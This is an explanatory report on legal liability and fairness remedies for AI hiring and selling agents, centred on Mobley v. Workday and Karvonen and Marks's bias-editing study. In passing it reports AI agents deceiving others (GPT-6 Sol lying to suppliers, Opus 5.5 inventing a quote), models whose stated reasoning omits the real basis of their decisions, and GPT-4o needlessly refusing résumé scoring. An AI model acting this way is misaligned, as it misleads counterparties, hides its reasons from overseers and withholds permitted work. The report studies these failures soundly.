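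The passenger only had to show that the airline had been careless. Discrimination claims that require intent are harder to prove, because attributing a chatbot's words to a company doesn't show that the company had a discriminatory motive. Disparate-impact claims avoid this problem because they don't require intent.

An employer may still be liable even if a manager approved the agent's shortlist. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable when a supervisor who was hostile to an employee's military service caused an unbiased manager to fire him. The case applies to software only by analogy, because the supervisor intended to get the employee fired. But even a fair manager who reviews only the shortlist can't help an applicant the agent left off it.

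### How Mobley's case against Workday began

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegation that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He also alleged that one of the jobs matched work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor, and that another company rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

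The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. According to Proskauer (2024), the court found that one man's experience did not show a broad disparity, and that he hadn't made clear whose use of the tools was discriminatory. He filed a more detailed complaint, and the EEOC supported him, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes.

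Workday argued that it only sold software and that the employment statutes didn't cover it. Judge Rita Lin disagreed on 12 July 2024. The federal statutes on race, age and disability define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer, and she held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers let Workday's tools reject some applicants and advance others. In her view, it made no difference whether software or a person did this.

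She tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor secretly builds a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and sells it to employers who don't know this. Workday's lawyer accepted that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

Judge Lin also limited who counts as an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet program to filter out everyone over 40, the program's maker is not an agent, because the program only carries out the employer's rule. An email provider that delivers the rejections isn't an agent either.

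Judge Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself and Workday had not recruited him. An AI agent that searches the web for candidates might come closer to being one. Lin also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. This left him with disparate impact, the theory that federal agencies have since stopped enforcing.

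### One group for everyone over 40

In May 2025, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. Unlike most class actions, it includes only people who choose to join. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 onwards. They qualify only if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, did not recommend them, and then either reported the result to the employer or rejected them automatically.

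Workday objected that it made no recommendations, so nobody could belong to such a group. Judge Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, a feature that rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A low rating could count as a refusal to recommend the applicant, even if a recruiter made the final decision.

Workday also argued that the applicants had too little in common, because employers chose which features to turn on and some applicants weren't qualified for every job they wanted. Judge Lin answered that they all shared one question, whether Workday's AI put people over 40 at a disadvantage. The alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms, so an applicant's qualifications might affect her damages but not whether she could join the suit.

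The group could be enormous, because Workday calculated that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Judge Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to avoid telling people about the case. Her ruling mainly let the plaintiffs notify others. It did not establish that the claims were true, because the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations at this stage.

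### The rulings and filings of 2026

Three more plaintiffs joined Mobley, and the case grew to include sex discrimination and claims under California's employment discrimination statute. In January, Judge Lin said the evidence suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June she refused to dismiss the California claims, although some plaintiffs lived and had applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also held that a vendor is directly liable under the state statute for its own part in hiring, so the plaintiffs don't first have to show that an employer is liable. Many large AI companies are based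 in California, so this reasoning could expose them to claims from applicants across the country.

One plaintiff may also argue that the tools inferred her health problems from signs such as medical leave. Judge Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff had added it without permission. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

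Workday denies all the claims. It told HR Dive that its tools make no hiring decisions and look only at job qualifications, and that its customers keep full control.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday says two companies built the three features in dispute and each employer decides whether and how to use them, so a court would have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday had acted as the employer's agent.

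This argument is stronger now than it was in 2025. An employer that lets software reject applicants has delegated more of the decision than an employer whose recruiter reads every application and glances at a score. The plaintiffs have alleged that a common system disadvantages applicants at every employer that uses it, but they now need evidence. Judge Lin will also examine the age collective more strictly than before.

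Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the case. The plaintiffs' statements cover 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, and the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from both groups. This weakens the inference that a quick rejection came from the AI, since a simple rule about licences can also reject someone at 1:50 a.m. But the comparison is little help in judging bias, because people who joined the case had probably been rejected everywhere. A better test would compare how often older applicants advanced before and after an employer turned a feature on.

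Such a test requires applicants' ages, which Workday says are missing from the data the plaintiffs obtained. Judge Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could help identify people over 40. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), the age plaintiffs could still sue separately if Workday wins, but few could afford an expert to study how the software works.

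### Whether the model's developer could be liable

Suppose a shop with 40 employees pastes applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. The chatbot does more than a spreadsheet, because it evaluates the applicants. But its developer never offered to screen them and doesn't know the shop is using it this way, so it is hard to say the shop delegated hiring to the developer. A company that builds a hiring product on the same model and sells it to the shop is much more like Workday.

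The agency theory also doesn't help people who apply to small employers, because the federal statutes cover an employer's agents only if the employer is large enough. If a vendor screens applicants for a six-person shop or shortlists nannies for a family, Title VII would cover neither the vendor nor its customer.

The EU's AI Act instead puts most duties on the "provider", usually the company that develops a system, and some on the deployer. A business that uses a general-purpose system to screen applicants can itself become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the car's owner has no deployer duties.

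The EU's new product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, makes software companies liable for defective products without proof of fault. It won't help a rejected applicant much, because it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, and its preamble states that discrimination alone does not trigger liability.

### Laws that require notice, audits or records

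Several laws now limit the excuses available to employers or require them to produce information that an applicant could use.

| Law | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 5 | Stops employers from using an automated tool as a defence to discrimination claims; requires notices about the tool | Defence barred since October 2026; main notice duties start in October 2027 |
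| New York City Local Law 144 | Requires a yearly independent bias audit and advance notice to candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |
| California employment rules | Require employers to keep records, including data from automated systems, for four years | In force since October 2025 |
| California privacy rules | Require larger businesses to give notice of automated hiring decisions and, with exceptions, a way to opt out | Compliance due from January 2027 |
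| Illinois HB 3773 | Requires employers to tell applicants that they use AI in hiring | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Requires notice of automated decisions and reasons for adverse ones | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Require logs, human oversight and notice to applicants | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |

Mills describes Connecticut as the first state to remove the defence that "the AI made the decision". A California statute that took effect in January 2026 had already barred a similar defence in civil cases generally. Connecticut's civil rights commission may take an employer's bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection.

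These laws can change quickly. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature postponed it and then replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect.

New York City has the longest experience with compulsory audits. Employers can be fined up to $1,500 per violation, with each day counted separately. But in December 2025 the state comptroller concluded that the city's enforcement had been ineffective, because staff misdirected complaints and reviewed published audits superficially. The city had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

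Even a properly enforced audit might not help Mobley. New York's audits compare selection rates by race and sex, not by age or disability, and the law does not require a tool to reach any particular result. He would learn from a notice that an employer used AI, but not what score he got. Records are more useful because an expert can use them to reconstruct the decision. California also requires them to be kept for four years, longer than the three years applicants there have to file a complaint.

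If the plaintiffs win *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, job applicants could see their own scores from Eightfold's hiring software without first proving discrimination. They still wouldn't see other applicants' scores. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold builds profiles of applicants and scores them without adequate disclosure. They rely on consumer-reporting law, which generally entitles people to see a report before an employer rejects them because of it, and to correct mistakes.

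### One case and no comparison

A single high quote or rejection can have many explanations. Mobley had more evidence because he had applied so often. Judge Lin compared his record to that of 100 similar applicants whom one employer had rejected. How much such a record proves depends on how often employers normally interview people with the same qualifications. If they interview 2%, someone who applies for 100 jobs has a 0.98^100, or 13%, chance of getting no interviews even without discrimination. If discrimination halves the rate to 1%, the chance rises to 37%, so a complete run of rejections is only about 2.8 times as likely with discrimination as without it. If the normal rate is 5% and discrimination halves it, the chance rises from 0.6% to 8%, which makes the run about 13 times as likely.

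This calculation treats every application as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A badly written résumé or a harmless quirk of the software would also affect Mobley's applications to one employer after another. Repeated rejections can suggest a common cause, but they can't show that the cause is race, age or disability.

Testing can sometimes show whether an agent treats people differently. Civil rights groups have long sent testers of different races to ask about the same flat, and in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a tester who received false information could sue under the Fair Housing Act. An applicant or a civil rights group could send an agent two versions of an enquiry under different names. This is easier with a car seller's agent, which answers anyone, than with an employer's, which might require identity documents or a video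 interview.

European law gives claimants some help. Once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that it did not discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected applicant in Germany wanted to know whom a company had hired instead. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to the information, but that a court could take the company's refusal into account. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data.

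The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that the system had caused the harm. It dropped the proposal in 2025.

### Evidence that plaintiffs cannot reach

American plaintiffs can demand documents from the other side once a case is under way, but Mobley's lawyers have had trouble getting the two kinds they need most. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of 29 May 2026 in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler let Workday withhold the data from its own bias tests. She held that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice.

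The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had publicly mentioned its testing. Judge Beeler replied that doing so did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results from people who say they were harmed. For this reason, Maatman and colleagues, who write for a law firm that advises employers, recommend having lawyers direct such tests.

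One drawback of that advice is that a Connecticut employer that wants credit for its testing will have to show the results, and so will probably lose the privilege. Companies may disclose good results and withhold bad ones, which would make voluntary disclosure a poor guide to how fair these tools are.

The plaintiffs also wanted data about everyone who had applied through Workday. Under Workday's contracts, employers own this data, as CDF Labor Law (2026) explains, and Judge Beeler found that Workday did not legally control it. The contracts let Workday hand over data under a court order, but she held that this did not amount to control. Workday had suggested asking the employers instead, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). Some of the employers the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to ask Workday.

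Judge Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs the workforce reports it had filed with the government, because Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff. The reports could show whether Workday knew of possible disparities, though they can't show what happened at hundreds of other companies.

### Agents that hide their users

In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang worry that if agents prevent price discrimination by hiding their users, the evidence of it could also disappear. They imagine an agent that shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the parcel sent to a locker.

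If the user suspects discrimination anyway, she can't show that the shop knew her race. She can't find a white customer to compare herself with, because the other customers are anonymous too, and the shop has no statistics by race for an expert to analyse. Federal courts also dismiss complaints that don't contain enough facts to make the claim plausible. She would need the shop's records to supply those facts, but she couldn't get the records until her case was under way.

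Mukherjee and Chang expect wealthy and technically skilled people to get this protection first, which would leave shops able to profile only the customers without it. They suggest that governments could provide or subsidise such agents, much as public libraries provide internet access. The protection would also make things difficult for programmes that help minority-owned businesses, because they need to know who their beneficiaries are.

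They also expect shops to ban anonymous agents, because customer profiles are profitable, and compare such bans to the laws that once made free Black Americans carry papers. The comparison is strained, because a shop may have good reasons to identify customers, such as stopping fraud or preventing bots from buying up scarce goods, and a refused customer can usually shop elsewhere. But a ban could still bring back discrimination that anonymity had prevented.

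If a shop knows nothing about its customers, there is no disparate treatment to prove, so losing the evidence matters less. The danger is partial anonymity. Alavi and Nozari found that the way an agent shops can reveal what its user would pay, and Mukherjee and Chang accept that leaks of identifying information would defeat the protection. If a shop exploited such leaks while its records contained nothing about race, the buyer would lose their privacy and still have no proof of discrimination.

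Buyers could still gather evidence. The user can save her agent's conversation and reveal who she is later. A consumer group could collect receipts from volunteers of known race and age, or send hundreds of agents that shop in different ways and compare the prices. These methods don't depend on the shop's records, though someone has to organise and pay for them.

### When the agent is the one discriminating

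Anonymity is less of an obstacle when the agent works for the employer or the seller. A screening agent usually reads the applicant's name and work history, and a car seller's agent gets messages from identifiable buyers. The applicant or buyer could then show what the agent knew about her. She would still lack evidence of how the agent treated others, and would need enough facts to get past the first stage of a lawsuit.

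An expert could make that comparison by rerunning her conversation under another name, but would need the original messages, the user's instructions and the same version of the model. Records alone may not be enough, because developers retire old models, and a model can change while keeping the same version name, as GPT-4.1 did.

A private seller might have none of this. She can delete the conversation when the car is sold, long before she has any reason to expect a lawsuit. Even if she keeps it, her agent may have quoted prices to only five buyers, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The agent's provider may have records of millions of negotiations, so it could find a pattern that no individual buyer or seller could see.

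Mukherjee and Chang propose that companies providing anonymous agents keep sealed records and release them only when a judge orders it. The proposal would work at least as well for agents that hire and sell. The records could identify the seller when her agent concealed whom it represented, so that the buyer knew whom to sue. But the provider would have to store a lot of private information, including what users were willing to pay and why they needed the money. Deleting the user's instructions would protect her privacy better, but those instructions may be the only proof that she told the agent to discriminate.

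## What makes agents treat others more fairly, and what does it cost the user?

Telling an agent not to discriminate takes almost no effort, but it failed in realistic hiring tests. Editing the model's internal representation of race and sex worked much better. Users can also take steps such as hiding names or shuffling the order of candidates. Some of these steps remove mistakes that also hurt the user, while others take away a real advantage the user had.

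### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from them. *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people whose interests it should consider. When Claude negotiates for someone, it should be "honest and considerate" toward the other side without representing their interests. It should also be courteous to the other side's AI agent if that agent is courteous in return.

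An agent that followed this guidance would keep the car owner's $7,000 limit secret but wouldn't invent a rival offer. The guidance is less clear about how the agent should treat the buyer who must have a car by Monday. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, because rules can't cover every situation, and they accept that this makes a model less predictable. The buyer therefore can't know in advance whether the agent will use her deadline to raise the price.

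Claude should generally follow a business's unexplained instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should be warier the more harm the instruction could do. An instruction to reject Black applicants would fail that test, while one to consider only recent graduates might pass.

OpenAI publishes similar guidance in its Model Spec, which it reorganised around five values in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of these values, care, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Another, honesty, includes being truthful about what the model knows, which should rule out an invented quote. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) notes that the highest-ranking rules, which users can't override, now put more emphasis on preventing lawbreaking. But OpenAI also moved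 its rule on controlling side effects to a lower rank, so users can explicitly override it.

That may change little, because users could already agree with a model on which side effects were acceptable. In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) told models to prefer actions that cause little disruption to users and non-users. It prohibited agents from deceiving people unless "applicable instructions" explicitly authorised it, which seemed to allow bluffing if a user asked for it. It also told models not to enforce law or morality, so an agent could refuse to skip older applicants but shouldn't report the employer on its own initiative.

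Both versions tell models to treat side effects as real even when they seem to be in a simulation, unless someone explicitly says otherwise. So by OpenAI's standard, Vending-Bench being a simulation doesn't excuse GPT-6 Sol's lies to suppliers.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about Claude.

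Usage policies put obligations on the customer instead. In late 2025, both companies required human review of high-stakes decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Anthropic has since revised its policy, but the changes listed in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) concern other matters, such as surveillance and weapons software. But human review may do little for applicants if reviewers copy the agent's recommendations, as people in Wilson and colleagues' experiment often did.

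### Whether a model would refuse to discriminate

Results from a related task suggest that models may obey users who tell them to discriminate. In Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments, older language models followed nearly all instructions to cheat. A written rule against discrimination isn't enough to show that newer models would refuse.

A good test would give a screening agent the same applications with different instructions. One could openly exclude a racial group, another could exclude it indirectly, for example by asking for people from a mostly white neighbourhood, and a third could set a genuine job requirement. Researchers would need to compare the shortlists, because an agent might object to an instruction and then follow it anyway.

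Measuring how fairness affects the user would also require counting unnecessary refusals. In the Japanese hiring study, GPT-4o often refused to score résumés without names, although nobody had asked it to discriminate. Even a fair model is not much use to an employer if it refuses this often.

Refusal can also deprive users of choices the law allows. In many places, a woman letting a room in her own home may lawfully choose a female lodger, and she may have good reasons to want one. A model that refused every request mentioning sex would deny her that choice, but one that followed every lawful instruction would let a private seller charge women more for a car.

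### How realistic details brought back bias

Earlier studies found that a few sentences against bias were enough to make language models treat applicants equally. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether those sentences still worked in a task more like real hiring, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They adapted two earlier tests, one of which used real résumés from IT workers, and changed the names or other details to suggest a different race or sex. The models then decided whether to interview each candidate.

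Karvonen and Marks included one of four instructions against bias in every request, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, and averaged the results over all four. In the simple version of the test, the racial gap ranged from close to zero to about two percentage points.

They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details from Meta, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11 in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. By comparison, the human employers in Kline and colleagues' field experiment favoured white applicants by 2.1 points. Some combinations of model, context and instruction produced gaps as large as 15 points. The models also favoured women, usually by less.

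Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason briefly before deciding removed the racial gap, but telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. An employer could therefore test an agent, find no bias, and then introduce bias by adding an ordinary instruction to be selective.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was influencing the models. They deleted phrases such as "people from all backgrounds" and ran the test again, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The gaps also ran in the same direction when the employer was General Motors or Palantir. The experiments don't show why ordinary company details have this effect.

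The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the preference. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but never mentioned either as a reason.

The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and evidence from newer ones is indirect. Hoffstedde and colleagues' study in Japan, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, also found that telling models to ignore sex made no meaningful difference. Vohra and Ravikiran found no large preferences in GPT-5.6 Terra or Claude Sonnet 5, but they did not test the effect of company details. Employers using a current model would need to test it with their own job advertisement and company description.

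### Editing the model's internal representations

A language model turns each word or part of a word it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. A concept such as race often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers. If researchers can find that direction, they can change the activations so that every candidate has the same value along it.

Karvonen and Marks first gave the models invented scenarios that differed in the race or sex of the person described. At each layer of the model, they calculated the average activations for the two groups, r₊ and r₋. They took the difference between these averages, divided each number by its usual spread σ, and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction u:

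u = [(r₊ − r₋) / σ] / ‖(r₊ − r₋) / σ‖

They then calculated the midpoint b between the two groups along this direction:

b = ½(r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

When the model later read a résumé, they moved each activation v to that midpoint and left everything at right angles to u unchanged:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the white average along the race direction is 3 and the Black average is 1, so the midpoint is 2. Résumés that would have produced values of 3.4 and 0.8 now both produce 2. The model can still use the rest of the résumé, but race no longer shows up along this direction. Karvonen and Marks made the same change for sex.

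The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It worked on real résumés even though the directions came from invented scenarios, which suggests the directions capture something general about how the models represent race and sex.

To see whether the edit damaged the models, Karvonen and Marks used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Model | Score before | Score after |
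|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

A simpler edit, setting the values along these directions to zero, badly impaired the Gemma-3 models. Moving the values to the midpoint did less damage and changed the average acceptance rate by no more than 1.8% in settings that were already unbiased.

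These losses are small, but MMLU doesn't measure whether a model picks good employees. The study compared only Black with white candidates and men with women, so it doesn't show whether the method works for age or disability. Most employers can't use the method on the leading commercial models, because their developers don't give customers access to the activations. The developer would have to make the edit, or the employer would have to run an open model.

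The edit helps only with equal treatment. A model that ignores race can still lie to every supplier, or disadvantage women by marking down applicants with career breaks.

### What users can do themselves

Users who can't edit a model can still change the input they give it and how they use its answers. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Method | What it helps with | What the user gives up |
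|---|---|---|
| Hide names and related clues | Equal treatment | Any useful information the clues contain |
| Fix criteria or prices in advance | Equal treatment and some kinds of exploitation | Freedom to adapt to each person |
| Average over the order of candidates | Equal chances for equally good candidates | A little time and money |
| Keep records and compare decisions | Detecting unequal treatment and lies | Some privacy, and possibly a legal defence |
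| Check factual claims before sending them | Honesty | Whatever the lies would have gained |

### Hiding names and other clues

An employer can remove names, pronouns, photographs and addresses before the agent reads an application. In the Japanese study, removing names eliminated almost all of the preference for women. But other details can reveal the same information.

Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a particular college's alumni group. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Editing the models' representation of race sharply reduced this preference, so the models were probably using the college as a clue to race, though the colleges' reputations could explain some of the difference.

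An employer can check whether edited applications still reveal applicants' groups by asking another model to guess each applicant's group. If the model guesses better than chance, the employer can remove or generalise the details that reveal the group, for instance by replacing the name of the college with "degree in computer science". The employer then loses some information about the quality of the degree, which may matter for some jobs. Details that show the applicant's work, such as a portfolio, are harder to give up.

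For a seller, weak clues are worth surprisingly little. In the earlier example, the owner gains about $83 more per buyer met if her agent always identifies the buyer's group and prices accordingly. Suppose the agent instead guesses from a buyer's writing style and is right 70% of the time. If a is the share of group A among the buyers it is quoting, her expected gain at price p is:

(p − 8,000) × [a(11,000 − p) / 2,000 + (1 − a)(13,000 − p) / 4,000]

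The best price is about $9,676 for buyers the agent assigns to group A, where a is 0.7, and about $10,038 for buyers it assigns to group B, where a is 0.3. With these two prices, the owner gains an average of $1,272 per buyer met, only about $12 more than with a single price. Yet a buyer can face a price $362 higher because of the agent's guess about her group. Ignoring weak clues would therefore cost the owner little and spare some buyers a large difference in price.

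Hiding clues is harder in a conversation, because the agent has to read what the buyer writes. One solution is to use two programs. The first talks to the buyer and passes on only her offers and questions about the car, and the second decides the price without seeing her name or wording. This wouldn't hide everything, since Alavi and Nozari found that the way an agent shops can reveal its user's budget.

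### Setting criteria and prices in advance

An employer can decide what the job requires and how much each qualification counts before the agent sees any applicants, which leaves the agent less room to justify a preference afterwards. "Two years of bookkeeping and experience with payroll software" is less open to interpretation than "only the top 10%", the kind of instruction that brought back bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. More specific criteria would probably reduce that bias, though the tests didn't compare them with instructions of this kind.

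Fixed criteria can still be unfair, as the diploma requirement in *Griggs* was. The employer also gives up the chance to recognise a candidate whose strengths it didn't anticipate.

A seller can set the asking price, her minimum and a rule for making concessions before anyone replies, such as closing 30% of the gap whenever a buyer raises an offer. Buyers who make the same offers then get the same replies, whatever their names. An independent valuation can help the seller choose a sensible asking price, and in Salinas and colleagues' tests it also removed most of the differences between names.

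But a concession rule rewards people who bargain hard. If some groups do this less on average, they will pay more even though the agent follows the same rule for everyone. A single non-negotiable price avoids this problem and also stops the agent from charging more to a buyer who needs a car by Monday.

That protection can be expensive for the owner. In the group-pricing example, the best single price earns her $1,260 per buyer met, while an agent that discovered and charged every buyer's limit would earn $2,500, so she would give up as much as $1,240. No real agent could find every limit, so the loss would be smaller, but it could still be far larger than the $83 from ignoring race. Equal treatment by race doesn't require this larger loss, because she can let the agent bargain over individual offers while preventing it from using the buyer's group.

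### Averaging over the order of candidates

An agent can remove an order effect by judging the same list several times with the candidates in different positions, then averaging the rankings. With three candidates, it could use the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each candidate appears once in every position. Eight products need eight such lists, out of 40,320 possible orders.

Candidate B still usually follows candidate A under this method and may suffer from the comparison, so adding reversed lists helps. If candidates tie after averaging, the agent should choose at random, since always picking the first name alphabetically would bring back an arbitrary advantage.

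Listing the candidates in several orders usually benefits the user, because it exposes mistakes like those in Roy and colleagues' tests, where a strong candidate could lose just by being listed first. Eight decisions would cost less than two cents at the price Morla and colleagues paid for decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5, although long applications or screenshots would cost more.

Shuffling the order of offers can't help sellers whose offers arrive after the agent has paid, so a buying agent should collect offers until a deadline and then compare them in several orders. The user waits longer and might lose an offer that expires, but may also find a better one. Averaging the results doesn't reduce a preference for a race or a famous brand if that preference is the same in every order.

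### Keeping records and comparing decisions

Some laws already require employers to keep records of an agent's decisions or arrange audits. To compare how groups fare, an employer can keep applicants' race, sex and age in a separate file that the agent can't read.

The employer could also judge each application under both a white-sounding name and a Black-sounding name, and advance the applicant if either version passes. Switching between those two names would then no longer affect the result. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4-mini, about 7.4% of pairs got different answers, split almost evenly between those favoring the white-sounding name and those favoring the Black-sounding one. The rule would therefore advance roughly 37 more people per 1,000 applicants. The employer would pay for twice as many decisions and some extra interviews. The rule covers only the names tested, so an applicant's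 college or writing style could still affect the result.

Because records can also help a rejected applicant sue, some employers may decide not to look for bias. But an employer that keeps no records can't show that its decisions were fair, and may go on rejecting good applicants because of a mistake it could have fixed.

### Checking what the agent says

None of these methods stops an agent from telling every supplier the same lie. A second program could catch such lies by comparing the agent's factual claims with the user's records before a message goes out. For example, it could have blocked Opus 5.5's invented soda price by checking it against the supplier's invoice.

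The check is less useful when the records are incomplete, and it can miss statements that are true but misleading. It can catch a bluff about the owner's lowest price if it is given the real limit, but the owner then has to trust another program with that secret. Honesty may also cost the user money. The false soda quote won a lower price, and a check would have prevented that. Unlike a mistaken rejection, the false quote did benefit the user, though she had no right to the saving.

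### Which methods users will choose

Even users who care only about themselves have good reason to correct errors, such as false beliefs about what a group will pay. Developers could make such corrections standard, along with shuffled lists and random tie-breaking, with little loss to users.

Competition may discourage the other remedies, as it may discourage honesty. If one developer's agent ignores accurate information about groups, some sellers will prefer a competitor's agent that uses it. A law that applies to every seller removes the first developer's disadvantage, as long as someone can detect violations.
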